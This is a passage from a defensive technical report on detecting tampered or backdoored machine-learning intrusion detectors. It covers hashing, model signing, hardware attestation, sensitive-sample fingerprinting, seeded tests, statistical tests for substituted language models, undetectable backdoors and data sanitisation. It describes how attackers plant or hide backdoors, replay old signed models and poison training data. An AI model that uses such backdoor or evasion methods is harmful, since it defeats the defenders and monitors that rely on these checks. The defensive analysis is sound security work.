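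Other sensors are a stronger safeguard. The hypothetical detector normally misses one attack in ten. If its misses are independent, an intact model has a one in a thousand chance of missing three attacks in a row that other sensors catch. The misses may not be independent, because an attack that is hard for one detector may be hard for all of them. Someone also has to compare the records and ask why the detector raised no alert.

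Extra sensors help less if the attacker can compromise them together. Kravchik and colleagues argue that backup sensors in an industrial plant protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because they usually have the same location and protection, and often the same supplier. Two security products that depend on one vendor's updates could have the same weakness.

An independent sensor may not reveal that the detector's model has been replaced if the replacement hides only one planned intrusion. The sensor might well catch the intruder, but the defender would learn of only one miss by the detector, which could be an ordinary error because an intact model misses one attack in ten.

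## Checking whether a detector has been tampered with

A defender who wonders whether a missed intrusion was bad luck or tampering can check that the detector is running the right files, or test it on inputs for which the right answer is known. File checks can reveal a change to a single weight, but they can't show that the original model was any good. Behaviour tests can also uncover faults in the original model, but only on the inputs the defender tries.

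### Hashes

A defender can check whether a model file has changed by recording its cryptographic hash at installation and recomputing it later. The hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing one weight in the model changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash should be infeasible, so a match means the file is the same as it was at installation. This works only if the attacker can't alter the recorded hash or the program that compares the hashes, so both belong on a different machine from the detector.

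The check has to cover everything that affects an alert. If it hashes only the model's weights, an attacker could still change the threshold or the program that computes the features. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar gap in applications built on downloaded models, where developers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings around them. Signing the whole release and verifying it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack in that paper.

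Hashing a model file adds little delay if the defender does it during the download. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a large language model, added less than 0.1% to the delivery time when done during the download and 53% when done afterwards. Many detectors are much smaller. The 1,000-parameter network used as an example earlier would fill about 4 kilobytes, so a defender could recheck it every minute.

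Frequent checks are worthwhile because an attacker can change a file after the defender has verified it. Kliukovkin notes that other software with access to the same storage could change the file, and that a program may reload its files after a restart without checking them again. Even a check just before loading doesn't detect later changes to the copy in memory.

Each legitimate retraining also changes the hash, so the defender would have to record a new one as soon as training finishes. An attacker could then target the system that records it.

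### Signed models

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular private key. The producer signs the model with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. This lets a customer check a new model from a vendor without having recorded its hash beforehand.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The customer verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Producers can sign with their existing keys and certificates, or with Sigstore, a service that doesn't require them to store a long-term key.

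In *Signing the Future*, a July 2026 OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac said that release 1.1 had come out the previous October and that 1.2 would follow soon. Release 1.1 added support for physical security keys, which are harder for an intruder to copy than a key stored on a server. The current format allows only one signed statement per file, so a model that has gone through many steps can end up with dozens of signature files. Version 2 should combine them. NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, and the data science site Kaggle has been adding signatures too.

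A valid signature proves that the files match what the key holder signed, but not that the training was sound. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, says that a model's performance and robustness depend on its training process and data, which a signature doesn't verify. The malicious computing provider in Cheng and Yuan's experiments could sign a backdoored model, and the customer's check would succeed. A check would also succeed on a model that an intruder had altered in the vendor's build system before the vendor signed it.

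CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally straight after training, to leave less time for tampering. The producer can also sign statements about the model, such as which dataset it used or how well the model scored on a test. A signature doesn't prove that a statement is true, but it tells the customer whom to hold responsible if the statement turns out to be false.

An attacker can also misuse a genuine signature. Kliukovkin points out that any model ever signed with an approved key will pass, so someone who controls the storage can substitute an older version. For an intrusion detector, this could hide an attack that only the newer version recognises, and the attacker wouldn't have to alter any model. The customer can prevent this by also requiring a particular hash or version number.

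The detector should refuse to load a model whose signature is missing, since an attacker with access to the storage can delete the signature. Kliukovkin accepts that this lets the attacker stop the software from starting. For a detector, that may be better than running a tampered model, because analysts would soon notice that the alerts had stopped.

### When the signed model isn't the one that runs

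Developers often convert a model to a smaller format before installing it on a cheap device. The signature on the original doesn't cover the converted file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied this gap in compressed language models. A producer who signs the converted file proves who released it, but not that they converted it honestly. To verify that, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

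Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded collections of such files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to reproduce its files exactly. In a trial on four collections, the published information alone wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common compressed format. After working out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the compression recipe, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one type of processor and five on another.

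A vendor that shrinks a detector to fit on a router could avoid most of this trouble by publishing the settings it used. The customer could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. A mismatch would prove tampering only if honest conversions always gave the same result.

### Hardware attestation

Remote attestation can provide evidence of what a machine is running, whereas a hash of a file on disk doesn't show that the detector loaded that file. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how attestation works. The defender sends a challenge to the detector's machine. A protected part of the hardware measures the installed software, typically by hashing it, and signs the measurement with a key that ordinary software can't read. The defender verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

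In the design described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the measurement covers the software loaded at launch, so it will not include an updated model that the detector loads later. Chantasantitam and colleagues extend attestation to later operations by measuring each operation's inputs and outputs, and report that this slowed common operations on language models by less than 11%. A detector could similarly hash each new model as it loads and add the hash to its signed report.

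According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of attestation evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer's systems. An attacker with physical access can undermine that evidence. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can run software outside the protected environment and still pass the check. The risk is greatest from insiders and for detectors in unguarded places, such as a remote substation.

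### Sensitive samples

A defender can't always inspect the model's files, for example when the model runs on a cloud provider's machines. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) proposes checking such a model with a few carefully chosen queries. The defender runs them on an intact copy, sends the same queries to the cloud model and compares the outputs.

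An input is useful for this if a small change in the model's weights W causes a large change in its output f(W, x). He and colleagues measure the sensitivity of an input x as

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

the squared size of the output's rate of change with respect to the weights. Suppose a model simply multiplies its input by one weight. If someone changes the weight from 0.50 to 0.51, the output for an input of 0.1 moves by 0.001, while the output for an input of 1 moves by 0.01. The larger input is the better test.

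The method starts with an ordinary input and adjusts it in small steps to increase S, while keeping it realistic enough that an attacker would not recognise it as a test. One input may not be enough, because if a unit in the network outputs zero for that input, changes to the weights that carry the unit's output forward do not affect the network's output. He and colleagues therefore generated 500 candidates and picked a small set that activated as many units as possible.

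The method was tested on image classifiers, using only hard labels. The table shows how often a set of samples failed to reveal the change, and how many samples were needed to reduce that rate to 0.01%.

| Change to the model | Missed with 1 sample | Missed with 2 | Missed with 3 | Sensitive samples for 0.01% | Ordinary images for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 3 | 38 |
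| Poisoning that makes a stop sign unrecognisable | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 3 | 166 |
| Poisoning that turns "stop" into a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 3 | 155 |
| Compression to a quarter of the size | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 25 | 252 |

The results for compression conflict. In one experiment, a check with eight samples missed the change 0.04% of the time, but in another, it took eight samples to get the miss rate below 1%. The failure rates also seem to come from testing thousands of sample selections against one altered model per attack. If so, they show how much the result varies with the samples chosen, not how likely the check is to catch a new kind of tampering.

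Soft labels made the test stronger. When the face recogniser gave probabilities to two decimal places, a single sample always revealed the backdoor. He and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knew it and trained the altered model on other sensitive samples, but this training made the change easier to detect.

None of these experiments used an intrusion detector. The method should be easiest to apply to neural-network detectors, especially if the defender can see the anomaly score as well as the alert. It doesn't suit decision trees, because their output changes only in jumps, so S is zero almost everywhere. For a tree, a defender might instead choose inputs just on either side of each threshold.

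Sensitive samples reveal changed weights, but an attacker who controls the machine may not need to change them. The attacker could keep the original model and add a small program that suppresses the alert only when a trigger appears. Every sensitive sample without the trigger would then get the correct answer.

### Seeded tests

Seeded tests, the harmless imitations of attacks mentioned earlier, check directly whether the detector still raises alerts. Suppose a replacement misses a share ε of them. The chance that it catches n independent tests in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the defender to have at least a 1 − δ chance of seeing a miss, that must be no more than δ, which gives

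n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The defender needs 299 tests if the replacement misses 1% of attacks, 29 if it misses 10% and 5 if it misses half. At ten tests a day, 299 tests would take a month.

The rule applies only if an intact detector would miss none of the tests. The hypothetical detector misses one attack in ten, so it would probably miss at least one of 29 tests even if nobody had tampered with it. The defender then has to check whether it misses more attacks than usual.

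A defender could distinguish a replacement that misses half of attacks from a detector that normally misses a tenth by running 13 test attacks and investigating if four or more are missed. An intact detector would miss four or more about 3% of the time, and the replacement about 95% of the time. If the replacement misses only a fifth of attacks, the defender would need about 140 tests for similar reliability, according to a standard approximation. These figures were calculated for this report.

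A trusted copy of the original model makes the comparison easier. The defender runs each test through both detectors and ignores attacks that both miss. If the detector always gives the same output for the same input, a single difference justifies an investigation. The formula also applies here, with ε as the share of tests that the copy catches and the replacement misses.

The tests also need to vary. Sending the same port scan 299 times shows little about other attacks, and a replacement detector built to miss only one planned intrusion will pass any number of tests that don't resemble that intrusion. If a backdoor depends on a trigger, the tests can reveal it only if they happen to include that trigger.

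How hard it is to test a detector for a backdoor depends on the trigger. In Walita and colleagues' water network, only 4,008 combinations of pump and valve settings were missing from the training data. A defender who suspected this kind of backdoor could add each combination to recorded attacks and check whether the detector started to miss them. Cheng and Yuan's trigger was a sequence of 34 log entries. If a log had 100 kinds of entry, there would be 10⁶⁸ possible sequences, far too many to try.

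### Healthy detectors can change their answers too

A detector's output can change without tampering. In *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks*, Ahmed and Neamtiu ran four common anomaly detection methods from three software packages on 55 public datasets and looked for points whose classification changed between runs on the same data.

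One package's isolation forest gave different answers across 50 runs on 54 of the 55 datasets. The method uses random samples of the data, and each run in the study drew new ones. On 21 datasets, an average restart turned more than 5% of correctly detected anomalies into misses. The worst case was a wine dataset, where 23.6% became misses after an average restart and 70% did at least once in 50 runs.

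If a detector behaved like this and lost 5% of its correct detections after a restart, a defender who had sent 299 tests and seen 299 alerts would see about 15 misses when repeating the tests. The promise of no false positives made by He and colleagues depends on the model always giving the same answer to the same input, so it wouldn't hold here either.

The study used general datasets, few of which resemble network traffic, and the variation came from refitting the model. A detector that loads a saved isolation forest should give the same answers after each restart. Defenders can therefore avoid much of the problem by saving the fitted model, or by recording the random seed to rebuild it exactly. If some randomness remains, they need to measure how much the answers normally vary before treating a change as suspicious.

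### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Customers of language models have a similar problem, since they could pay for one model and receive answers from a cheaper one. A model's answers to the same prompt normally vary, so comparing them one by one doesn't work. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) instead compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service.

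They use the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k is a measure of how similar two answers are, the squared distance is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average. The distance is large if answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by comparing texts position by position. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates it.

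For a detector that returns only "alert" or "no alert", the squared distance simplifies to 2(p − q)² by this report's derivation, where p is the probability that the trusted copy alerts on an input and q is the probability that the deployed detector does. The test then compares how often the two detectors alert on the same input. If the trusted copy alerts in 90% of runs and the deployed one in 70%, the squared distance is 0.08.

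Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test rarely detected when a provider served a compressed version of a smaller model. Its power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is what chance alone would give a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The distance could also be large between two genuine copies of the same model, because providers run different software.

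According to *DiFR* (2025), Zhu and colleagues test a service by taking one answer per prompt from it and usually 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranking the service's answer among them using the copy's probabilities. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally likely. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an audit of services that pass queries on to 16 models from ten families, and an attempt to estimate what share of queries a service sends to a model other than the one it claims to use. That estimate matters because an occasional substitution is harder to notice.

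The useful part for intrusion detectors is the comparison with a trusted copy that runs on the same software and receives the same inputs. Most detectors give simpler and more stable answers than a language model, so the test should need fewer queries to find a broad change. But if the replacement behaves like the original on every input in the test, repeating the test will not reveal a backdoor.

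### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that practical behavioural tests cannot detect some backdoors. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an efficient algorithm with query access to both the original and the altered model has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. With a secret key, the attacker can slightly change any input to get the output they want.

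The construction hides a signature check inside the model. The altered model treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a signature on it. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the original answer otherwise. A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Even someone who has seen inputs that activate the backdoor can't make new ones.

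The proof applies to every behavioural test above, including sensitive samples and comparisons with a trusted copy's answers, as long as the tester has only query access and realistic computing power. However, the altered model contains an extra signature check that changes the file's hash, so one comparison with a trusted copy of the file reveals the change.

Without a trusted copy, a defender may be unable to find the backdoor even by studying the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for particular kinds of model. One is a network trained with random Fourier features, a method that computes fixed random features from the input and learns how to combine them. The attacker chooses the random numbers dishonestly but otherwise follows the normal training procedure on the real data. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from a clean one, even with access to the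 full network and the training data, if a certain mathematical problem is hard. They proved a similar result for a simple type of random neural network under a different assumption.

These proofs show that such backdoors exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. The attacker also has to produce an input with exactly the right values. That could be difficult on a network, where features such as Kitsune's depend on timing and recent traffic that the attacker only partly controls. Still, testing alone can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. If the model had no backdoor when the defender received it, checking its hash takes less work than testing and gives stronger evidence that it is still clean. A hash can't show whether an untrustworthy supplier  put a backdoor in the model before delivery, because it proves only that the defender is running the supplier's model.

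### A second detector

A defender could also keep the trusted copy running on a separate machine and send it the same traffic as the deployed detector. If an attacker replaces the deployed model, the copy should still alert on any intrusion the original would have caught, so the defender doesn't have to guess in advance which intrusion the attacker is planning. The two models will sometimes disagree after a genuine update, but the defender can review just the alerts that the old model raises and the new one doesn't.

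The copy has the same weaknesses as the original, including any backdoor from the supplier. A detector from another supplier, trained on different data, is more likely to catch what both the original and the copy miss. Differences between its results and the original's are harder to interpret, since two detectors will often differ even when neither has been tampered with.

The second detector must also examine traffic that the first one labels normal. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues propose a "shadow sensor", a closely monitored copy of a server that processes packets flagged by an anomaly detector and detects whether they cause an attack. This spares analysts from reviewing false alarms, but the shadow sensor receives only flagged packets, so it has nothing to examine if an attacker has stopped the detector from flagging them.

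Sending it a random sample of unflagged traffic would help. If a replacement misses all ten malicious flows a day on the hypothetical network, a 10% sample would contain about one of them a day, and a 1% sample about one every ten days. The cost depends on the monitoring. Cretu and colleagues estimate the average delay as

l′ = l(1 − s) + l·O·s,

where l is the normal delay, s is the share of traffic sent to the shadow sensor and O is how many times slower it is. One of the two monitoring systems they consider is 44 times slower than normal. By their formula, a 10% sample would make the average request take 5.3 times as long, compared with 1.43 times for a 1% sample. The other system adds about 20%, so even the larger sample would raise the average delay by only 2%. Checking copies of the traffic afterwards would avoid the delay, but the attack might already have succeeded.

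### Training on sanitised data

If a defender no longer trusts a detector, retraining it on the same contaminated traffic could reproduce the fault. *Casting out Demons* mainly proposes a way to clean the training data first, without labels. The method assumes that any particular attack appears only for a short time.

Cretu and colleagues divide the traffic into slices of about three hours and train a small anomaly detector on each. Every detector votes on every packet in the training data. If the share of "abnormal" votes is above a threshold V, they leave the packet out of the final training set. A detector trained on a slice that contains an attack may accept that attack, but most of the others should reject it.

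They tested this on 500 hours of real traffic from three servers. They used the first 300 hours for the small detectors, the next 100 for training and the last 100 for testing. The traffic already contained attacks on web forum software. The table shows the results for Anagram, the byte-sequence detector described earlier, and for Payl, which learns how often each byte value occurs.

| Detector and server | Attacks detected, original data | Attacks detected, cleaned data | False alarm rate, original data | False alarm rate, cleaned data |
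|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram had learned the attacks as normal behaviour and missed all of them until the researchers cleaned the data. Cleaning improved detection but increased false alarms in five of the six cases. On the hypothetical network, a rise from 0.01% to 0.34% would mean about 340 false alarms a day instead of 10. The results are close to a best case, because Cretu and colleagues chose values of V that gave the best detection.

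A patient attacker can defeat the vote. When the researchers put the same attack packet in every slice and in the data used for the final model, Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. The attacker may not need to put the packet in every slice. With 100 slices, equal votes and V at 0.35, an attack packet stays in the training data if at least 65 of the small detectors accept it. If only detectors trained on the attack accept it, the attacker has to be present in 65 slices, or about 195 of the 300 hours, which an intruder who has been on the network for months could easily manage.

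Cretu and colleagues suggest that organisations share models of what they consider abnormal. An attack that looks normal at one site because it was present throughout training may still look abnormal at another. An attacker would then have to contaminate the training data at every site during the same period.

A defender who retrains a detector that may already contain a backdoor needs to keep new harmless inputs while excluding those that carry the trigger. Yudin and colleagues add random noise of increasing strength to each input and measure how much the model's output changes. Noise can break a trigger, so they expected the largest changes in inputs that carry one, smaller changes in unfamiliar harmless traffic and the smallest in familiar traffic. They tested the method on network intrusion and Android malware detectors they had poisoned, and report that in preliminary results it separated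 trigger-carrying inputs well from unfamiliar harmless ones. The defender still has to choose the right amount of noise, because too little leaves the trigger intact and too much also changes the model's output on harmless traffic.
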